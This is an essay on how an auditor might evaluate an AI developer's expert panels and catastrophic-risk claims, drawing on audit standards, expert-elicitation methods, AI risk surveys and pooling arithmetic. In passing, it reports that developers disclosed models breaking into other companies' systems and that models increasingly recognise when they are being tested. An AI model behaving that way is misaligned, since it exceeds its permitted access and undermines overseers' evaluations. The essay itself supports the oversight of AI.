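International Standard on Auditing 500 applies in many countries. Under the version issued by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (*International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500*, 2025), before using the work of a company's expert, an auditor must evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, understand the work, and decide whether it is suitable evidence for the particular claim in the accounts.

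An expert can be distinguished in a field without being competent on the particular question. An actuary who specialises in property insurance may know little about pensions, and an eminent virologist may have gone twenty years without watching a beginner work in a laboratory. Capability means being able to use that competence in the circumstances. A competent virologist who gets only one afternoon to read 400 pages of transcripts is not capable in this sense.

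Experts are less objective when they have money at stake, review their own earlier work, or fear the consequences of an unwelcome answer. The FRC says employment always threatens an expert's objectivity, so an auditor can't ordinarily regard a staff expert as more objective than any other employee.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Appendix A of its *AS 1105* sets similar requirements and explains how to examine the expert's work. The auditor tests whether the data the company gave the expert are accurate and complete, whether the expert's significant assumptions are reasonable, and whether the method suits the purpose. For the virologists, the data are the transcripts they read. One assumption might be that the amateur has no experienced friend to ask. The method is reading conversations rather than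 watching beginners try.

The PCAOB staff's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) explains that none of this requires the auditor to repeat the expert's work or check every technical point. That is close to reasonableness review. PCAOB inspectors found that some auditors only filed the expert's report, which is acceptance on trust. Others tested the financial data an expert had used but not the geological or engineering data. An AI auditor would make the same mistake by confirming that all six virologists answered "low" without checking that the transcripts came from the model the developer released.

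The IAASB, the international board that writes ISA 500, is revising the standard. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would strengthen the requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable. The board is taking comments until December 15, 2026.

### How much checking is enough

Under AS 1105, the auditor needs more persuasive evidence when the expert's work matters more to the conclusion, when the risk of a serious error is higher, and when the company has more power to influence the expert. The evidence can be less persuasive when the expert is more skilled.

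The PCAOB staff give the example of a petroleum engineer whose pay depends largely on the company's earnings and who reports to its chief financial officer. If the reserves matter to the accounts and the risk of error is high, the auditor has to closely examine the data, assumptions and methods that most affect the engineer's result. The auditor can do less when an equally important pension estimate comes from an experienced actuary at a respected firm that has many clients and no other ties to the company. If the doubts about an expert are serious enough, the auditor may decline to use that expert's work.

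A developer's in-house panel resembles the engineer much more than the actuary. Once the tests are saturated, the conclusion depends mostly on the panel's opinion, and its members may own shares that gain value if the model goes on sale. The risk of error is also high, because nobody has yet seen the harm and learned from it. The members may be very skilled, but an auditor will have trouble confirming this. Actuaries sit professional exams and their forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, but nobody licenses people to judge how much a chatbot helps a beginner grow a virus. An auditor who uses the PCAOB's scale will therefore usually end up near its demanding end.

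### Six questions about a panel

The following questions apply to a formal panel, and equally to a quick staff survey like the one Anthropic used for automated research.

1. Whom did the developer ask, and whom did it leave out? The auditor should see the list of invitations as well as the list of participants. If ten virologists received an invitation and six took part, the four who declined may have disliked the confidentiality terms, or may have expected nobody to listen. It also helps to ask two or three outsiders whom they would have expected to find on such a panel.

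2. What does each expert stand to gain? Salary and shares are the obvious interests. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that outside assessors may hold equity too, since some come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for a time. Others depend on repeat contracts or hope for a job. An expert who helped design the filter has a different kind of stake in its success, much like the WTO experts who had worked on the rival assessment. The experts should disclose the facts and leave it to the auditor to decide whether they amount to a conflict.

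3. How long did each expert work with the model? Two days spent trying to rescue a failed experiment with the model's help will teach a virologist things that a selection of transcripts won't. The auditor should also find out which version each expert used, and whether the safeguards were on.

4. What exactly was the question, and which answers could the experts choose? "Could the model give a beginner everything needed to make this virus?" invites a no. The same virologist might well say yes to "Could the model raise a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 5%?" A form that offers only "yes" and "no" also hides how unsure people were. The auditor needs the form itself, including earlier drafts if the wording changed.

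5. Did the experts answer in private? In *Brexit* research on food prices, each expert gave a lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimate confidentially to a facilitator. The facilitator kept the individual answers anonymous when presenting them. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) explains that this reduces pressure from peers and from the group. Discussion is still useful, but the auditor should ask for the answers from before it as well as after.

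6. What happened to the people who disagreed? The auditor should compare the individual answers with the published summary and see how the developer replied to each objection. If someone changed an answer, it matters who had spoken to them and whether anyone questioned the reassuring answers as closely.

The auditor can start by asking the developer's staff these questions, but under AS 1105, staff answers alone never provide enough evidence that a control works, so the auditor also needs records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists interviews, incident records, internal test results and logs among the sources for a developer's own auditors, and an outside auditor could request the same. Usage logs, for example, would show whether an expert who reports spending twenty hours with the model did so.

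### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The accountants' approach looks weak where AS 1105 lists reputation and standing among the signs of an expert's ability. Writing about his research in the magazine Resources, the mathematician Roger Cooke says that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Cooke devised the best-known method for weighting experts by performance, often called the Classical Model. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report on 33 applications of it between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, meaning that their stated uncertainty matched how often they were right.

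*Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that the method uses two kinds of questions. The first are the questions of interest, which existing data can't answer. The second, called calibration or seed questions, come from the same field, and the analyst knows the true values or will learn them during the study. In the usual version, experts give three numbers for each question: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.

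If an expert's ranges are accurate, the true values for 20 seed questions should fall about once below the low number, nine times between low and middle, nine times between middle and high, and once above the high number. The calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. If Anna's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, her score is about 0.6. Ben's ranges are too narrow, so his counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, and his score is about 0.0001.

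An information score then rewards narrow ranges, and the two scores combine as

weight ∝ calibration × information.

Even if Ben's information score is twice Anna's, she gets over 2,000 times his weight, so an expert can't make up for overconfidence by giving precise answers. Analysts often go further and exclude everyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off, which they choose to maximize the combined panel's score.

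Researchers dispute whether this beats a plain average. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the first 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* ran a fairer test on 33 later studies, setting the weights on some seed questions and scoring them on the rest. Cooke's weights had won in all but one of these studies when scored on the questions used to set them. On the held-out questions, their statistical accuracy fell below that of equal weights, though they still scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that also counts how informative the answers are. Much of this evidence comes from papers Cooke co-wrote.

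The cut-off may be part of the problem. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions. With the optimised cut-off, one or two experts received almost all the weight, and the panels did little or no better on new questions than they did with equal weights. Without the cut-off, the panels' error score was 13–19% lower than with equal weights.

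Another objection is that a study may have only ten or so seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. That is a good reason not to rank one decent expert above another, but ten questions can still expose a bad one. If an expert's ranges really did contain the truth 90% of the time, the chance of them missing it on at least five questions out of ten would be about 1 in 600.

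The most useful result for an AI audit may be that asking experts how unsure they are improves predictions more than weighting the experts by performance. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) drew on 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The baseline was an equal-weighted combination of the experts' middle values. Combining their full ranges with equal weights, then taking the middle of the result, gave predictions 46% better than the baseline. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. A developer can ask experts how unsure they are by changing the form they fill in.

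Good seed questions about AI risk are harder to find. Virologists could predict the results of laboratory trials in which beginners use a model to grow harmless microbes, before those results come out. But an expert who predicts those trials well might still be poor at judging what a determined attacker could do with a year to work, and nobody can run a trial to check that judgment.

### Mapping the range of defensible views

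Nuclear engineers have long worked without such feedback. Reactor designers want to know about earthquakes that might occur once every 10,000 years, which is too rare for any expert to build a track record. In the 1980s, two large American studies produced very different average estimates of the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Regulators and industry then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which concluded in 1997 that many of the problems came more from how such studies used their experts than from the seismology.

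Under the committee's procedure, as later guidance has refined it, a study should represent the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. Roughly, that means the best estimates, the spread of opinion around them, and the extreme views that a competent person could still hold. The committee did not ask for a consensus or a vote.

A SSHAC study divides the experts by role. Resource experts present data without promoting an interpretation. Proponents argue for their own models. Evaluators must set aside their own preferences and weigh every model, including those of people outside the study. A separate panel reviews the work from the start so that it can object before the answer is final. Studies can be done at four levels of effort. At the third, which American nuclear studies commonly use, a single team evaluates the evidence through at least three workshops, one on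 the data, one on competing interpretations, and one on the consequences of the team's provisional choices. At the fourth, several evaluators work separately under a facilitator.

The team sets out the result as a tree in which each branch is a defensible model with a weight. Suppose evaluators gave a weight of 0.6 to the view that a beginner with the model would succeed 1% of the time, 0.3 to the view that it would be 5%, and 0.1 to the view that it would be 20%. The average is

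0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.1%.

Almost half of the risk comes from the branch with the least weight. A developer could truthfully write that "most experts put the chance at about 1%" and still leave out most of the risk.

There is little evidence that SSHAC studies get the right answer, because the earthquakes are too rare to check them against. The studies do produce a documented account of which models the team considered and why each got its weight, which the Australian apple assessors failed to give. But careful procedure doesn't guarantee realistic extremes. The study for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada used the most elaborate SSHAC level, and at very low probabilities it implied shaking so violent that seismologists later doubted the rock could transmit it.

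The higher levels also take years, while Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major AI model releases. A developer could still adopt the division of roles in that time, with the engineer who built the filter arguing for it as a proponent and someone else evaluating it.

### How many opinions a panel amounts to

AS 1105 warns that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. Statistics can put a number on this for a panel. Suppose each of *n* experts makes an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates then has variance

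(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

An average of *m* fully independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Twenty experts with a correlation of 0.4 count as 20/8.6, or about 2.3, independent experts. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2.5 here. Six virologists with a correlation of 0.1 would count as four, more than the 20 experts do.

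The correlation has to be between the experts' errors. Agreement alone doesn't indicate a problem, since twenty people may agree because the answer is obvious. The auditor can estimate the correlation from seed questions if there are enough of them. Otherwise, the auditor has to judge it from what the experts share, such as an employer, a set of transcripts, or a briefing from the same manager, and should try several values. The exact value doesn't matter if the conclusion needs ten independent opinions and the panel is equivalent to only three at any plausible correlation.

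Even the formula may overstate how much averaging helps, because it assumes that errors have a finite variance and so shrink steadily when averaged. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' single-number forecasts vary widely, with occasional errors so large that the average may never settle as more forecasts are added. This is another reason to collect ranges and to look at the individual answers before averaging them.

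### What a reassuring answer is worth

Suppose that, before hearing from the panel, an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance the model has crossed a danger threshold. If the model has not crossed it, the panel will say so 95% of the time. The panel reports that the model is below the threshold. How much this should reassure the auditor depends on how often the panel would have said the same about a model that had crossed it.

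If it would have done so half the time, Bayes' rule puts the remaining chance that the model has crossed at

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 5.5%.

If it would have done so only one time in ten, the chance is

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 1.2%.

Both panels could submit identical reports, but the remaining risk would be nearly five times as high with one as with the other. The six questions are meant largely to find out which kind of panel the developer convened. A leading question, hand-picked transcripts or a manager in the room each makes it more likely that the experts would have given a reassuring answer regardless of the truth.

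A warning from the weaker panel, by contrast, raises the chance that the model has crossed the threshold from 10% to about 53%, because a panel that reassures so readily rarely warns about a model that hasn't crossed it. An auditor can therefore take such a panel's warnings seriously even while doubting its reassurances.

The result also depends on the starting figure of 10%, and experts across the field disagree about such figures. If the starting figure is 30%, the same two panels leave 18% and 4%. An auditor who uses this calculation should publish the starting figure so that readers can substitute their own.

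The hardest input to obtain is how often the panel would miss a real danger. One way to estimate it is to include test cases among the material the experts review. These could be transcripts in which a human specialist secretly coached a beginner through a harmless but comparably difficult procedure, to test whether the experts notice how much help the beginner got. This only works if the experts can't tell the test cases from the rest, and a small number of cases will give only a rough estimate. If the panel missed 2 out of 20, its true miss rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 32%. With the original starting figure of 10%, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold would then be between 0.1% and 3.6%.

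## How disagreement about AI risk limits deference

To judge how much a panel's reassurance is worth, an auditor needs a starting estimate of the risk, but estimates in surveys of AI experts vary too widely to provide one. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a 2022 chart in which experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 range from 0.1% to 100%. Hanania would normally trust an expert consensus, but thinks experts in this field can't agree on anything.

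AI experts largely agree on which dangers exist and who should deal with them. They disagree most about how likely the worst outcomes are, and a developer that calls a risk "low" is making a claim about that likelihood. The consensus is thin because experts agree on few specifics, or agree only on the basis of the same scant evidence.

### What the surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One of the panel's early reports, LEAP (2025), draws on 277 experts from computing, industry, economics and think tanks, 58 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 1,022 members of the public. In May and June 2026, the Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median expert said 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, and the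 median superforecaster said 0.1% and 2.4%. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the same round, which also covered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely they thought extinction, or a lasting and severe loss of power for humanity, was. It published the results in September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that 1,489 researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. For what appears to be the same survey, Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more.

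Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may revise their answers over several rounds. For each kind of risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy. For 18 of the 24 kinds of risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more if present practices continue.

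| Question | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute panel | Median 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 | The same panel | Median 0.3% (experts), 0.1% (superforecasters) |
| The same by 2100 | The same panel | Median 5% (experts), 2.4% (superforecasters) |
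| Extinction or lasting, severe disempowerment | AI researchers, for AI Impacts | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Saeri and colleagues' experts | Mean 21.5% |

A developer and a critic could both truthfully cite experts on the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030, the developer at 0.3% and the critic at 21.5%. The critic's figure is about 70 times higher, largely because the two figures answer different questions. The critic's covers catastrophes that cost $100 billion, which one very bad cyberattack could do, while the developer's covers the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The critic's figure is also a mean, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while the developer's is a median, which they can't.

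Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for their mean. The interval shows how precisely they know the panel's average. The range of expert opinion is wider, and a reader could easily confuse the two.

The people who answer such surveys may also be more worried than those who don't. Of the 826 experts whom Saeri and colleagues invited and could track, 20% took part, and they rated only the risks they specialised in. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts approached replied. Half of those who replied, or about 5% of everyone approached, put the chance at 10% or more. The views of the roughly 90% who didn't reply are unknown.

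Estimates of AI risk also depend on how the question is worded. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, the general public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5% under one form of the question and 1 in 15 million under another. The second form asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Wording may affect experts less than the public, but an auditor shouldn't assume that it has no effect on them.

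### What experts agree on

The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, lists dangers ranging from biased algorithms to catastrophic loss of control over AI systems. Experts can agree on such a list without agreeing on how likely each danger is, but an auditor can still use it to ask why a developer left out a recognised danger.

Saeri and colleagues also found that, for most kinds of risk, experts agreed that developers of general-purpose models bear high responsibility for acting. They counted a rating of responsibility or vulnerability as consensus only if more than 60% of the experts chose the median answer and at least 90% came within one point of it on a five-point scale.

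Experts agree that precautions help and that rapid progress is dangerous. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assume practical, cost-effective precautions, the severity they expected fell for all 24 risks, and their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both thought that faster progress raises the risk because it gives society less time to adapt. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

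Many researchers have signed public statements too. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* calls reducing that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, which probably made it easier for people with very different estimates to sign. According to ACS's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*, more than 1,250 AI researchers and executives warned in a July 2026 letter that the world may need the option to slow AI development and lacks the means to do so. But the signatures don't show how many of the signatories' colleagues disagree.

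### Where they part company

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study mostly expected "substantial" harm, the middle of five levels, but they disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and misalignment, than about risks such as cybercrime, where past losses give experts a starting point.

Whether AI will soon accelerate its own development, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, is just as contested. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that leaders of AI companies think this has begun. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about it. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% thought that AI could already improve itself with little human help, 21% expected this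 within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said never.

Some of this dispute is about things that can be measured. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion, in which growth becomes infinite by a definite date, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time between one generation of AI and the next must shrink rapidly towards zero. If the generations take 12 months, then six, then three, and so on, an endless series of them fits into two years. If no generation can take less than a month, only five fit. An auditor reviewing a claim about self-improvement could therefore ask how long each generation took and which steps can't be shortened.

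Surveys about the coming decade don't help an auditor much in assessing a model that a developer wants to release next week. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10% but calls the risk from present models low. These views are consistent because he expects future models to be far more capable. An auditor therefore can't use his ten-year estimate to reject an assessment of a current model, and a developer can't clear its next model on the grounds that he considers present ones low-risk.

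Expert opinion also changes faster than researchers can survey it. AI Impacts published its survey answers 21 months after collecting them. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control very soon. One person's change of mind proves little, but an auditor should report when the experts gave their answers and which models existed at the time.

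### Why more discussion may not help

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together the two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

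Neither group moved far towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap between them, about 20 percentage points, by only about one point. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years were closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive and how complete the disaster would be.

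It is not obvious which group an auditor should prefer. The specialists understand the technology, but many of them chose the field because the technology worried them. The superforecasters have a good record on questions that resolved within a few years, but they may not be as accurate about an event with no precedent.

Experts sometimes only appear to disagree. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine an AI system tricking a person into building a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks such a project would probably fail because every step must happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Larsen is describing a system much smarter than today's, while Xing is describing how hard laboratory work is. An auditor would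 have to ask both about the same system before concluding that they disagree.

### When experts earn trust

Probably the best reason to defer to experts is that their predictions have been checked against outcomes. When a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, anyone can count how often it rains on such days. This lets people who have never studied meteorology judge whether to trust the forecaster, and it quickly shows forecasters when they are doing badly. Such feedback is almost entirely missing for AI catastrophe. Karnofsky (2024) pointed out in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that there were no case studies of AI-assisted weapons production and no statistics from which to estimate how often it would happen. The systems that would pose the danger didn't exist yet either. Drug regulators, by contrast, can ask for trials that measure defined effects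 on health.

Since then, developers have disclosed real incidents in which models broke into other companies' systems. Experts can use these incidents to learn how containment fails and to check who predicted it. But they still have to guess how often such a failure would end in mass deaths.

A second reason for trust is that independent people have checked the same conclusion. If ten laboratories repeat an experiment and nine get the same result, their agreement is strong evidence because each could have found something different. AI risk has few independent checkers. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, told NPR that the people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. METR discloses that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with company staff. These ties make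 agreement among AI risk experts less informative than agreement among strangers, though they don't make the experts' opinions wrong.

Outsiders can also trust experts more easily when a field has agreed methods, because they can check whether an expert followed them. Nuclear engineers, for example, have an accepted way to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core. But Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warns that evaluation is getting harder because models are increasingly aware of being tested.

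Some questions come closer to meeting these conditions than others. Estimates of cybercrime rest on recorded losses, and an expert who has watched dozens of beginners fail at a laboratory procedure has had feedback on how hard beginners find it. The Forecasting Research Institute scores its panel's forecasts as events unfold, so some members will build a track record on AI in particular. An auditor can therefore defer more to a security engineer about how quickly attackers find a flaw than to anyone about the chance of extinction.

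### Uncertain science and divided publics

In trade law, *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)* (Peel, 2012) proposed that tribunals adjust the standard of review according to how uncertain the science is and how much society disputes the risk. Peel draws on social scientists such as Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who argued that ordinary expertise is not enough where facts are uncertain, values are in dispute and the stakes are high. When the science is very uncertain and the risk is highly disputed, there is a good case for tribunals to defer more to the government, because a tribunal can't settle the science and a government answers to the people who disagree.

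For most parts of an AI risk assessment, these parameters don't change the depth of review. Whether the filter screens every conversation is neither uncertain nor disputed, so the auditor checks it strictly. Whether an amateur would still fail in the laboratory is uncertain, but hardly anyone disputes that the amateur ought to fail, so the auditor reviews the experts' reasons.

The hardest questions include whether a developer may let its models do most of the research on their successors. Experts disagree about the danger, and the public is divided about whether to accept it. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that in a September 2026 poll for Politico, 45% to 51% of people in each of six Western countries wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, while 31% to 40% wanted to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a poll from the same month in which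 Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

On such a question, Peel's parameters would favour deferring to a government but not to a developer, which has no public mandate. The dispute is therefore a reason for the auditor to defer less to the developer, and to say in the report that the choice belongs to a public body. If a government has made the choice by law, the auditor again has reason to defer.

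Peel's proposal also rewards assessors who avoid finding things out, because uncertainty earns them more latitude. This weakness matters more in AI than in the apple trade. A developer could skip an expensive trial with beginners, call the science uncertain, and ask the auditor to be lenient. The auditor should allow latitude only for uncertainty that the developer could not have reduced at reasonable cost before release.

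### Doubt about both figures

If qualified experts disagree a hundredfold about a risk, a developer can't justify calling it "low" by citing experts who believe it is, because equally qualified experts don't. The auditor has to look at the reasons behind the rating, and if they amount to an impression that a disaster seems unlikely, the auditor has little basis for accepting it.

The developer can fairly reply that an auditor who changes a risk rating from "low" to "high" has no better support, because the same disagreement undermines the auditor's experts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to confident predictions of doom by telling Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. That requirement also applies to claims that the risk is low.

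An auditor can reject a developer's risk claim without offering its own estimate. "The developer has not shown that the risk is below 2%" can be true whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. The developer chose to make the claim and wants to use it to justify releasing the model, so it is reasonable to expect the developer to support it.

This rule need not block every release, because many conclusions don't depend on the disputed numbers. A developer might object that no amount of evidence will get the whole field to agree, but the worried experts and the sceptics can both accept that a model adds little risk if it can't do a task that every recognised route to a weapon requires. Sometimes the disagreement also doesn't affect which policy is best. A reader commenting on Hanania's article argues that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, because either is far too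 high.

Reassuring forecasts can also be circular. Another comment on the article suggests that some forecasters are unworried because they expect governments to step in. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel likewise wrote that they expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill 10% of humanity. If an expert rates the risk as low because they assume safeguards will work and auditors will catch the failures, an auditor can't cite that opinion as a reason to check less.

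### One panel, two verdicts

A common way to deal with disagreement is to average the estimates. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model if it would give a beginner more than a 2% chance of growing a dangerous virus. The developer asks 20 virologists. Ten say 0.1% and ten say 10%.

The arithmetic mean is

(0.1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.05%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so the two answers become 0.001001 and 0.1111. Their geometric mean is

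√(0.001001 × 0.1111) = 0.01055,

and converting back gives 0.01055/1.01055, or about 1.0%. The model breaches the 2% limit under one rule and meets it under the other, on identical answers.

| Pooling rule | Result | Limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.05% | Breached |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | Met |
| Median, after adding one more sceptic | 0.1% | Met |
| Median, after adding one more worried expert | 10% | Breached |

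The arithmetic mean gives the correct overall chance if one camp is right and the auditor has no idea which, because the risk would be 0.1% in half of such cases and 10% in the other half. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all 20 virologists are interpreting the same evidence with some random error, and their estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

The choice of rule determines how many worried experts it takes to stop a release. Four worried virologists out of 20 are enough to push the result above 2% with the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean of odds requires 13. The geometric rule also gives confident optimists great influence. If the ten sceptics had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would barely move, but the geometric result would fall from 1.0% to about 0.1%, and a single answer of zero would bring it to zero.

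Real forecasts show the same effect on a smaller scale. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, collected six estimates of the chance of an AI disaster, ranging from 1% to 40%. It published a combined figure of 9.7%, which matches the geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean is 17.3%.

If a developer has to pool experts' estimates, it should choose the pooling rule before it sees the answers, and the auditor should recalculate the figure with the alternative rules. But in the virologists' case, a pooled figure hides the most important fact about the panel, which is that its 20 members hold two incompatible views of what a beginner can do. None of them thinks the chance is 1% or 5%, and at least ten of them are badly wrong.

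### What to demand in place of an average

The auditor can ask for every expert's low, high and best estimates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts. A developer who publishes only the spread of best guesses therefore leaves out about half the variance. Variances add, so if both sources have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the total standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points.

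Next, the auditor needs to find out why the dissenters disagree, starting with whether they answered the same question as everyone else. Even careful researchers can misreport what a panel was asked. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that a report had presented figures as the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, when panellists had only judged which scenario would best match reality, and the Institute agreed to correct it. The same reader noticed that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, and doubted whether the answers were probabilities.

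If the question was the same, the dissent may concern facts or values. Saeri and colleagues similarly distinguish disagreement about who is exposed to a risk, which better evidence could resolve, from disagreement about who ought to be responsible, which it couldn't. A virologist who dissents because the transcripts left out failed experiments is raising a factual point that the developer can answer. If the virologist instead argues that no commercial benefit could justify any risk of a pandemic, the dispute is about the acceptable level of risk, and the auditor should record it as an objection to that level, not to the risk estimate.

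The auditor should weigh dissent by the reasons for it, not by how many experts share it. If 19 virologists consider only how an amateur could reach the model through the public website, and a twentieth points out that contractors use it without the filter, the twentieth has found a gap in the assessment even if the other 19 outvote them. A dissenter who simply prefers a higher risk estimate deserves less attention, unless they have a reason that the others haven't answered.

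The auditor can then ask both camps what observation would change their minds. The virologists' dispute is fairly easy to test. The developer could give the model to 50 beginners and ask them to carry out a harmless procedure of similar difficulty. The probability that all 50 fail is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) if each has a 10% chance of success, and about 95% (0.999⁵⁰) if each has a 0.1% chance. Fifty failures would favour the sceptics by more than 180 to 1. An auditor who initially thought the two camps equally likely to be right would then estimate the chance of success at about 0.15%, well below the limit. Five successes would be enough to nearly rule out the sceptics' figure.

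The result would be only as good as the stand-in procedure, and a determined attacker may practise longer than a volunteer. Some disputes have no such test. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups' best questions barely narrowed the gap between them. The developer can still say that no test is available, which is useful to know before anyone relies on its estimate.

Until somebody runs the trial, the auditor can check whether the developer's conclusion holds under both camps' estimates. The model meets the 2% limit if the true figure is 0.1% but not if it is 10%, so "below 2%" is not yet a sound conclusion. The developer can change the model's safeguards instead of arguing about virology. A filter that denies usable help to at least four out of five beginners who want it, even when they keep trying, would bring the worried camp's 10% down to 2% or less. The conclusion would then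 depend on how well the filter works, which the auditor can test, rather than on which virologists are right.

This demand could give the most extreme expert a veto. If one virologist says 90%, hardly any safeguard would be enough. The auditor can leave an estimate out of the range if its author gives no reason for it, or gives one that the evidence contradicts. But the auditor has to explain the exclusion and apply the same rule to low and high estimates, so an unexplained 0.00001% should be excluded as readily as an unexplained 90%. Being extreme is not enough to exclude an estimate, particularly one that warns of danger, because wrongly ignoring a warning usually does more harm than wrongly heeding one.

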